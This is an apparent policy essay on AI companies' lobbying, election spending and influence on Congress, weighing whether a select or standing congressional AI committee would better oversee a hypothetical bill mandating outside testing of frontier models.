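The largest technology companies still spend the most on lobbying, but the AI developers are growing faster from a small base. Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026) gives these figures for April to June 2026:

| Company | Federal lobbying, April–June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Meta | nearly $6 million |
| Alphabet (Google) | $5.3 million |
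| Microsoft | about $3 million |
| Anthropic | $1.97 million |
| Nvidia | $1.25 million |
| OpenAI | $1.2 million |

Together, the six companies paid for 324 lobbyists, 111 of whom worked for Alphabet. They had employed 307 in the first quarter, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic, Nvidia and OpenAI had no federal lobbyists four years ago.

*Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta again led the large technology companies in the third quarter, spending $5.9 million on lobbying. By POGO's count, OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million, 23% more than in the second quarter and 61% more than a year earlier. The 23% increase implies a second-quarter total of about $6.1 million, well above the $4.4 million total from Issue One's figures for the same three companies. The two groups may treat payments to outside firms differently,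 so it's safer not to combine their numbers.

Lobbying reports give one total for everything a client lobbied on. Meta's figure therefore includes children's online safety, and the reports don't show how much of it went to AI. Bloomberg Government instead adds up the fees Washington lobbying firms received for AI-related work, which came to almost $130 million in 2025. That measure probably overstates spending on AI, since a client can mention AI in a report that is mostly about something else.

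Lobbying disclosures are more useful for showing which issues companies raise than whom they meet. In the second quarter, Anthropic lobbied on export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards, among other issues, and its lobbyists met members of both chambers and White House officials, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). The filings don't list which members a company met, so they can't show whether the committees with jurisdiction got most of the attention.

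Some of these companies can also avoid a committee by appealing to the president. Issue One says that the White House intervened to spare Zuckerberg and Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, from testifying at a Senate hearing on child safety scheduled for July 2026. Zuckerberg also sits on the White House's AI advisory council, as do the head of Nvidia and the investor Marc Andreessen. Issue One campaigns against this kind of influence, and its account doesn't include the companies' side. If that account is right, the committee had the formal power to call both executives, but the companies got help from the White House, which had more influence over the committee's majority.

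When executives do testify, the chair's choice of other witnesses affects whether anyone on the panel challenges them. In May 2023 Altman told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee, then under a Democratic chair, that Congress should create an agency to license the most capable models. He appeared beside an IBM executive and Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the industry. Two years later Altman testified to Cruz's Commerce Committee with executives from Microsoft, the chipmaker AMD and the data center company CoreWeave. The panel included no outside researcher or critic, and Altman now said that requiring government approval before a model's release would be "disastrous". Two hearings can't establish a trend, but at the second any challenge to the companies' claims had to come from the committee members themselves.

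AI companies hire from government too. OpenAI's in-house lobbyists include Meghan Dorn, who had worked for Senator Lindsey Graham for five years, and in the fall of 2026 the company hired former Army secretary Dan Driscoll about two months after he resigned. These are individual cases, and nobody has yet tracked all the staff of the committees that oversee AI into their next jobs, as Shepherd and You did for Congress as a whole.

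### Where the companies disagree

The companies disagree most clearly over state laws. In May 2025 the House Energy and Commerce Committee added a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws to a budget bill. Several large technology companies and investors wanted federal limits of this kind, but Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued publicly against the ban. The House passed the bill by a single vote, and in July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the ban.

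Like the swaps bill that Citigroup helped write, the ban met far more resistance outside the committee that approved it. This doesn't prove that the industry had captured the committee, because many of its Republicans sincerely preferred one national rule to 50 state ones. Anthropic's opposition was probably a minor cause of the defeat, since governors and state attorneys general of both parties had campaigned against the ban and senators had their own states' laws to protect.

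Chip exports divide the companies along different lines. Anthropic has pressed for tight controls on exports to China, which would hold back its Chinese competitors. Nvidia has lobbied against the controls because they reduce its sales. Members of Senate Banking and House Foreign Affairs can therefore hear a well-funded case from each side, as members of the commerce committees did when local and long-distance telephone companies fought in the 1990s.

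The rivalry protects the public less when the companies want the same thing. Every developer needs more data centers and the electricity to run them. Hickok and Rotenberg cite exit polls in which 76% of voters in the 2026 midterms opposed a new data center in their community. But no rich company has much reason to take those voters' side before the energy committees.

### Election money on both sides

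The disagreement over regulation also shaped the 2026 elections. Super PACs, which may spend unlimited sums on a race if they don't coordinate with the candidate, formed two networks, each with one arm for Democrats and one for Republicans. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national standard that overrides state laws. Its main donors were the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, who gave $25 million (Sataua, 2026, *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*). Public First wants stronger safeguards. Amodei gave it $1 million, and Anthropic gave millions to an associated nonprofit on the condition that the money not go toward elections (Sledge, 2026, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*).

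AI super PACs spent $79 million on races for 68 House and Senate seats. Campaign Legal Center reports in *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) that AI companies, executives and investors gave more than $180 million to political groups before the election. The $180 million counts donations, some of which had not been spent or went to groups that don't disclose their donors.

A large share of the spending went to a House primary in New York in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written the RAISE Act, New York's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million to help him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, but Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result is weak evidence of what voters thought of regulation. The spending may have mattered more as a warning to legislators that sponsoring an AI bill could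 bring millions of dollars into their next primary, for or against them.

After that race the networks became cautious. Sledge found that by late October only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future mostly backed candidates in safe seats, who would win anyway and might remember the help. The largest bet on a close race was the $4.8 million that two super PACs spent on Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to a Democrat who had called her "Data Center Darline". In October Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Leading the Future had just over $20 million left.

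In the most expensive race, the side in favor of AI safeguards spent almost twice as much as its opponents. The evidence therefore doesn't support what an advocate for stricter AI rules told POGO, that "all of the money" is on the side of no regulation. But Public First's backers include Anthropic, a frontier AI company, and the rules that suit Anthropic may not be the ones an independent expert would choose.

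Little of this spending can be tied to committee seats. The best example is in Nebraska. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) reports that crypto groups spent almost $13.5 million against the opponent of Senator Pete Ricketts, whom they supported because of his seat on the Banking Committee. Public First's Republican arm also spent about $274,000 backing Ricketts. The committee handles chip exports as well as crypto, so his seat may have interested Public First too, but the group could also have backed him for his views.

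### Staff on loan to Congress

Lobbying reports and campaign filings cover only part of an industry's influence. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), an early study of the subject, Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on US AI policy. Fifteen described agenda-setting, in which companies influence which problems policymakers work on. Thirteen mentioned advocacy, ten mentioned influence over academic research, and nine mentioned control of information. The interviews gathered impressions from a small sample before the companies' lobbying and election spending reached its present scale, and they can't show how often the companies succeeded. Still, agenda-setting is a plausible worry about the Insight Forums and the Democratic commission, because both met before there was a particular bill to argue over.

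Outsiders other than companies can also set an agenda. Congressional offices have few technical staff, and many borrow fellows paid by outside organizations. In October 2023, Brendan Bordelon reported in Politico that the foundation Open Philanthropy was funding AI fellows through a nonprofit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Current and former fellows worked at federal agencies and for the House Science and Senate Commerce committees. The foundation, since renamed Coefficient Giving, gets most of its money from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and has long funded work on catastrophic risks from AI.

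Critics feared that the fellows would draw attention away from present harms such as discrimination. They also suspected that the licensing rules favored by some people who fear an AI catastrophe would protect the leading developers from smaller competitors. Moskovitz had been an early investor in Anthropic, so the foundation had a tie to the industry. Horizon and Open Philanthropy denied that the program promoted a particular policy. That December, Politico reported that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia were helping to pay for a different group of AI fellows in Senate offices, through the American Association for the Advancement of Science.

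Neither program counts as capture under Carpenter and Moss's definition without evidence that it changed policy, and a foundation isn't the regulated industry. But a fellow is a very clear example of Hall and Deardorff's legislative subsidy, because an outside group supplies a person who works in the office full time. Many members have no fellows, and the offices that do usually choose ones whose views suit them. The main effect may therefore be to help members who already care about catastrophic risk, or about keeping American companies ahead, act on those concerns.

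Congress could avoid the problem by paying for the expertise itself. Thirty technical specialists at $150,000 each would cost $4.5 million a year, less than Meta spent on lobbying in the third quarter of 2026.

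## Would a dedicated AI committee improve oversight or ease company influence?

A dedicated AI committee could hire the kind of technical specialists that congressional offices now borrow from outside groups. But AI companies would also know which members and staff to build relationships with. Which effect would be larger depends mostly on the committee's powers, and the people who proposed one in late 2026 left those powers vague.

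### The proposals

By early September, Senator Ruben Gallego, Democrat of Arizona, had asked Senate leaders to create a bipartisan select committee on AI when the next Congress convenes on January 3, 2027. He wrote to them after reports that researcher Jacob Coxon had left Anthropic and warned that companies were rushing to build AI systems that can improve themselves. According to his office's *Gallego Urges Senate Leadership to Establish Bipartisan Senate Select Committee*, the committee would have leaders from both parties and the power to issue subpoenas. It would hold hearings on subjects from national security to children's safety and produce "actionable legislative recommendations".

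Targeted News Service carried a similar request, dated September 28, from Senator Ben Ray Luján, a New Mexico Democrat. *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI* (Keith, 2026) reports that he wants a dedicated panel because AI is moving faster than Congress's laws and oversight structures.

On November 19, John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, wrote to Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, the two senators competing to become majority leader. He suggested a select committee on AI with "the power and resources" to help the Senate keep up, working alongside the existing committees (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026). He added that the committee would help Democrats look like the party to trust on AI, but that argument is unlikely to make Republicans more willing to join.

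Van Hollen favored a joint committee. *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance*, from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, proposes one to deal with automated AI research, in which AI systems develop better AI.

All of these proposals are for select or joint committees rather than standing ones, and Gallego, who was the most specific about powers, proposed only that the committee make recommendations. A joint select committee could still be powerful, depending on the resolution that creates it. In 2011 Congress promised a quick vote, without amendments, on any plan from its temporary deficit committee, which had six members from each chamber. The members couldn't agree on a plan, so neither chamber held the vote.

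Senate Democrats reelected Schumer by secret ballot on December 1 (MPR News, *Schumer is reelected Democratic leader, defeating an insurgent challenge from Van Hollen*, 2026), with 12 votes going to Van Hollen (Lee, *The Senators Who Voted for Van Hollen Over Schumer*, 2026). Before the vote, some senators had withheld public support for Schumer while they negotiated for committee assignments or leadership posts. A new AI committee would give a leader more seats to trade, so some might go to members whose votes he needed.

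Schumer has relied on existing committees before. When his AI working group finished its roadmap in 2024, its members took their recommendations to the Senate's committees (Fortune, 2024). He then urged the chairs to report AI bills (Senate Democrats, *Majority Leader Schumer Statement After Convening Committee Chairs*). Little came of that, which may make him more willing to try something else. In late November, Senate Democrats were still debating how to set limits on AI quickly (Associated Press, *Senator proposes select committee on AI*, 2026).

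Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee until January, objects to a separate committee, and so do some of the Democrats who are about to take over existing ones. They have a stake in this, because a new committee would take attention and perhaps work away from theirs. But they also have a good argument, because existing committees already produce AI bills. The House Science Committee took up ten at its June markup alone, according to Representative Lofgren's office. Those bills then stalled waiting for House leaders to schedule a floor vote, and a new committee wouldn't control the schedule either.

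Senate Democrats would also need Republican help to create an AI committee. Opponents can filibuster a resolution that sets up a select committee, so passing one may take 60 votes. A new standing committee would require a change to the Senate's rules, and ending debate on a rules change ordinarily takes two-thirds of the senators voting. Hickenlooper expected Democrats to hold 56 seats at most. The House adopts its rules by simple majority at the start of each Congress, so Democrats there could create either kind in January without Republican votes.

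### Earlier AI committees

The European Parliament has used both a committee that only studied AI and committees that wrote the law. Its 33-member special committee on AI first met in September 2020 and had no power over legislation. It held hearings for about a year and a half, and the full Parliament adopted its report in May 2022. The European Commission had already proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the standing committees had spent months arguing over which of them should handle it. The Parliament finally gave the bill jointly to the internal market and civil liberties committees.

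The special committee may have been most useful in preparing its chairman, the Romanian liberal Dragoș Tudorache, who became one of the Parliament's two lead negotiators on the AI Act. He had spent well over a year hearing from companies and their critics before he had to draft anything. The two committees then added duties for developers of general-purpose models that the Commission's original draft had lacked, which one would not expect if that time had made him an ally of the industry. The full Parliament approved their version by 499 votes to 28 in June 2023.

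That November, the French, German and Italian governments resisted, arguing that developers of these models should mostly regulate themselves. Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, both young AI companies, had lobbied against strict rules. The final law requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them and look for dangerous weaknesses, but it lets them do the testing internally. The companies didn't need to win over the committees, because national governments had to agree to the law too.

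The UK House of Lords set up a temporary select committee on AI in 2017, which closed after publishing a report with 74 recommendations in April 2018. The permanent Lords committee on communications and digital policy, which covers a much broader subject, studied large language models (the technology behind chatbots) and warned in 2024 that large AI companies might capture their regulators. One example can't show that broad committees are more alert to capture, but the Lords didn't need a dedicated AI committee to notice the risk.

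The speaker of the Texas House created a select committee on AI in April 2024, with Giovanni Capriglione, a Republican, as chair. In December Capriglione introduced a broad bill that would have put duties on private companies that use AI to make important decisions about people. Business and free-market groups attacked it, and in March 2025 he replaced it with a much narrower one, which mostly restricts government agencies and bans a few harmful uses. The governor signed that version in June. The select committee gave the subject an informed sponsor, but it didn't protect his bill from lobbying once he introduced it.

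None of these bodies was a permanent committee with sole control over AI law. The closest evidence on that design comes from older industries, especially nuclear power.

### A testing bill under today's committees

One way to compare the possible designs is to follow a hypothetical bill through each. The bill would require developers of the most capable AI models to let an outside evaluator test each model before release. Advocacy groups have asked for something close to this. On September 16, 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation wrote to Senate leaders with other groups, including Common Cause, which had attacked the nuclear committee fifty years earlier. They asked for mandatory, independent audits of AI models and for the government, not the companies, to set the safety standards (ARI, 2026).

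Most of what matters to a company would be in the details the bill has to settle: who chooses and pays the evaluator, which dangers the tests cover, whether a failed test delays a release, and whether the federal rule replaces state ones. A company could support the bill in public and still avoid most of the burden by winning the right to pick its own evaluator.

In the House, the bill would probably go to both Energy and Commerce and Science. The Senate usually sends a bill to one committee based on the bill's main subject, so this one would most likely go to Commerce. A sponsor can sometimes change that by writing the bill differently. For example, if it gave the testing to the Energy Department's laboratories, the Energy Committee would have a claim to the bill.

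The effect of dividing power over a bill depends on whether the sponsor needs approval from every committee or just one. Suppose again that each committee independently has a 30% chance of siding with the companies.

| What the testing bill needs | Chance it clears committee |
|---|---|
| Approval from one committee | 70% |
| Approval from two committees | 49% |
| Approval from two existing committees and a new one | 34% |
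| Approval from either of two, whichever the sponsor prefers | 91% |

The true differences would be smaller because real committees aren't independent, but the table shows why divided jurisdiction can help or hurt the same bill.

California's legislature, which also sends AI bills through several committees, offers the closest evidence. A 2024 bill, SB 1047, would have required developers of the largest models to undergo yearly outside audits. The Assembly's appropriations committee weakened other parts of the bill, partly in response to Anthropic's requests, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A version of the next year's bill, SB 53, would have required outside audits from 2030, but the legislature dropped that requirement shortly before passing the bill, which Newsom signed. Companies had lobbied on both bills, but the sponsor also needed the signature of the governor who had vetoed SB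 1047, so it's hard to say how much the lobbying contributed to the removal of the audit requirement.

Most members of the commerce and science committees joined because of issues other than AI, such as health care, telecoms or space. AI companies therefore face fewer members who sought their seats because of AI than they would on a dedicated committee. The companies' donations and lobbyists also compete with those of many other industries. Both points are inferences from how donors and members behave elsewhere, but the evidence behind them is fairly good. A former aide's contacts on one of these committees are useful to an AI company, but the company would also need contacts on several others.

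The main weakness of spreading AI oversight across several committees is that each has to learn the subject separately, and few have staff who could tell a rigorous safety test from a superficial one. Members who aren't sure what a test should measure will tend to ask the developers, who have run the most tests.

Divided jurisdiction works better for investigations than a dedicated AI committee. According to IAPP, Senator Josh Hawley wrote to OpenAI's chief executive about plans for a Homeland Security subcommittee on disaster management to investigate the company's role in a July cyberattack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hawley chose to act even though a disaster subcommittee is not a sensible starting point for AI oversight, and AI companies can't easily lobby every panel that might investigate them.

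The Nvidia inquiry shows a benefit and a drawback of dividing oversight among several committees. Lawmakers have been asking whether the chipmaker complied with export controls, and on November 23 its board reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive after President Trump pressed it to. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) lists the lawmakers who reacted, including the Republican chairs of the House Intelligence and Foreign Affairs committees and the select committee on China, who said jointly that the reinstatement did not erase the national security questions. All three panels were due to interview Huang on December 1. But on November 30, *House Democrats fume as GOP cuts Intelligence Committee out* (Solender and Curi, 2026) reported that Republicans had excluded the Intelligence Committee from a briefing with him. When several committees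 are involved, a majority can leave one out and still claim to be investigating.

### The same bill with a select committee

Under Gallego's plan, a select committee would hold hearings on model testing and recommend a bill, but Commerce would still decide whether to take it up. The evidence is mixed on whether a committee can get results this way.

The best example in favor of a dedicated committee is the House select committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, which has no power over bills. In March 2024 its chairman, Mike Gallagher, and its senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi, introduced a bill to ban TikTok unless its Chinese owner, ByteDance, sold it. The Energy and Commerce Committee approved the bill 50 to 0 two days later, the House passed it 352 to 65 the following week, and it became law in April. TikTok had lobbied hard against it and urged users to call Congress.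 But TikTok was an unusually easy target because few members wanted to be seen defending a Chinese company, and OpenAI and Google have more allies in Congress.

The House AI task force, which also had no power over bills, was much slower. It reported in December 2024. Sixteen months later, on April 27, 2026, its former leaders introduced a bill combining more than 20 proposals, many of them based on its recommendations, according to *Reps Lieu and Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Advance American Leadership* (2026), from Representative Lieu's office. The technology changed a great deal during those months.

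A body without formal power can also obstruct. When Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a bipartisan draft AI bill, the House Democrats' AI commission rejected it as too weak for the moment. In a statement reproduced by Capitol Releases, the commission said that many of the outside organizations it had worked with, including companies, unions and civil society groups, agreed. This could be useful scrutiny of a weak bill, but it also shows how an advisory body can collect objections from everyone it consults and give them more weight than they would have had separately.

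A select committee would contribute to a testing bill mainly by gathering facts. With the subpoena power Gallego wants, it could obtain companies' internal test results, including those for unreleased models. A committee that compared two companies' results on the same danger could write a much better standard than one that heard only prepared testimony. This is an inference from the limits of Schumer's forums and the House task force, which had to rely on what companies chose to tell them.

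Donors would have less reason to court members of a select committee, because donors seem to pay for control over which bills advance, and the committee would have no such control. Few members would seek a seat to help local jobs, because the committee couldn't hand out benefits. It might instead attract members who are worried or enthusiastic about AI. If the resolution guaranteed both parties a real say in choosing witnesses, companies with opposing interests could challenge each other's claims in public.

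Staff careers are a bigger worry. A committee that lasts two or four years has to hire quickly, and its technical staff will need new jobs when it closes. AI companies would be the obvious employers, though staff might also return to universities or go to CAISI. Shepherd and You studied congressional aides in general, and there is no comparable evidence on technical staff. Still, an aide who is about to apply to a company may not want to write the most damaging chapter about it.

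The companies could also wait for the committee to close. A select committee may do more to expose a problem than to keep Congress working on it.

### The same bill with a standing committee

A standing committee on AI would write the testing bill, hold the markup and send its version to the floor. If it took over the other committees' authority, the bill would need one approval instead of two, which would improve its chances according to the arithmetic above. But the outcome would depend heavily on one chair. A sponsor who meets a hostile chair now may be able to redraft the bill for another committee. With a single committee, she would have to wait for the chair to change or persuade House or Senate leaders to bypass the committee.

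A dedicated AI committee probably wouldn't replace the existing committees. Chairs rarely give up jurisdiction, as the efforts to consolidate homeland security oversight after 2001 showed. Energy and Commerce would claim consumer protection, Foreign Affairs would claim chip exports, and a bill on AI testing might need the new committee's approval on top of all those it needs now. That would suit a company that wants no law at all, and would spread responsibility for failure across more committees.

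Donors would almost certainly give more to members of a dedicated AI committee, as they do to committee members in state legislatures. Insurers raise their donations the most there, and a frontier AI company would resemble those insurers if its federal business went mostly through one committee. That comparison is an inference, and AI donors don't always get the results they want, as the 2026 elections showed.

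Party leaders could use an AI committee to help vulnerable members raise funds, as they have used House Financial Services. Members from Silicon Valley and from districts with large data centers would also ask to join. They would know more about the industry than most of their colleagues, and many of their voters would depend on it.

Concentrating AI decisions in one committee would also raise what clients pay for lobbyists with contacts there. In 2011, the Washington Post counted nearly 100 registered lobbyists who had once worked for one of the deficit committee's 12 members. That committee was temporary and dealt with the whole federal budget. Fewer industries would lobby a permanent AI committee, but its former aides could offer clients a lasting connection to the people who decide nearly everything those clients want from Congress.

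The standing committee would be better informed, at least at first. Members could stay for a decade and learn which tests catch real dangers and which ones companies pass easily. Permanent staff could build relationships with independent evaluators and notice when a company quietly changed its methods. The evidence on the Office of Technology Assessment supports the idea that committees need in-house experts to make good use of outside ones. But the nuclear committee also had long-serving specialists, and they became promoters of nuclear power. An AI committee might likewise start by asking whether a model is safe enough to release and, ten years later, ask how to speed up the tests.

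Rivalry among the companies would help protect the testing bill from capture, but only on some questions. Anthropic has supported stronger safeguards, while the donors to Leading the Future have wanted lighter ones, so the committee would hear well-funded arguments for and against mandatory testing. The companies' interests are closer on who picks the evaluator, because all of them would benefit from a friendly one and have trade secrets to protect. Small developers might oppose the bill because they can't afford the tests, or ask for an exemption that the public should support. The large companies might accept costly tests partly because their smaller competitors would struggle with them. These are predictions based on the telecoms cases.

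### What would decide between the designs

Supporters of a dedicated committee can argue that Congress is already giving much of the AI industry what it wants by passing no binding federal rules. An industry that gains from delay benefits when responsibility is spread among 15 committees, because all of them can be active without any being to blame. Bipartisan safety talks in the Senate had stalled by late September, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). If a committee's members had reputations that depended on AI oversight, they would find it harder to let the subject drop. Regular hearings might also keep the public interested, and the banking committees were toughest on the banks when the public was watching.

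Opponents of a dedicated committee can point out that AI bills already get through the existing committees, then stall on the floor, in negotiations between the parties or at the White House. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that in mid-September Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, were pressing congressional leaders to hold a vote on their AI bill. A new committee would do nothing about a leader who doesn't want a vote. Once public interest faded, the companies would still be dealing with the committee every week, while most of their critics had moved on. Opponents can also point out that a permanent committee is very hard to get rid of, since Congress took 31 years to abolish the nuclear one.

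Much of this disagreement is about where bills get stuck, which could change in January. If the new Democratic majorities schedule AI bills for the floor but committees fail to send them good ones, the case for a dedicated committee becomes much stronger. If committees keep sending bills that leaders ignore, supporters' effort would be better spent on the leaders.

A few features of the committee's design would matter more than whether it is called "select" or "standing". Other committees should keep the right to hold their own hearings and issue their own subpoenas on AI, because rival investigations are the easiest way to check a chair who is friendly to the industry. Members should include known critics of the industry as well as its supporters. The committee should also have enough technical staff to examine raw test results, and its term should not end just as those staff have learned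 the job. A bill on AI testing should need fewer approvals than it does now.

On the current evidence, a select committee with subpoena power looks like the safer first step for a testing bill. It could get the facts that Congress lacks, it would have little control over legislation for donors to pay to influence, and any mistake in its design would end when the committee expired. It would need a deadline for sending a draft to the committees with jurisdiction, and those committees would need a deadline to act on it. In the House, the Speaker can impose one. In the Senate, the chair of the Commerce Committee could decline to take up the draft, and by then the companies would have had two years to prepare their arguments against it.
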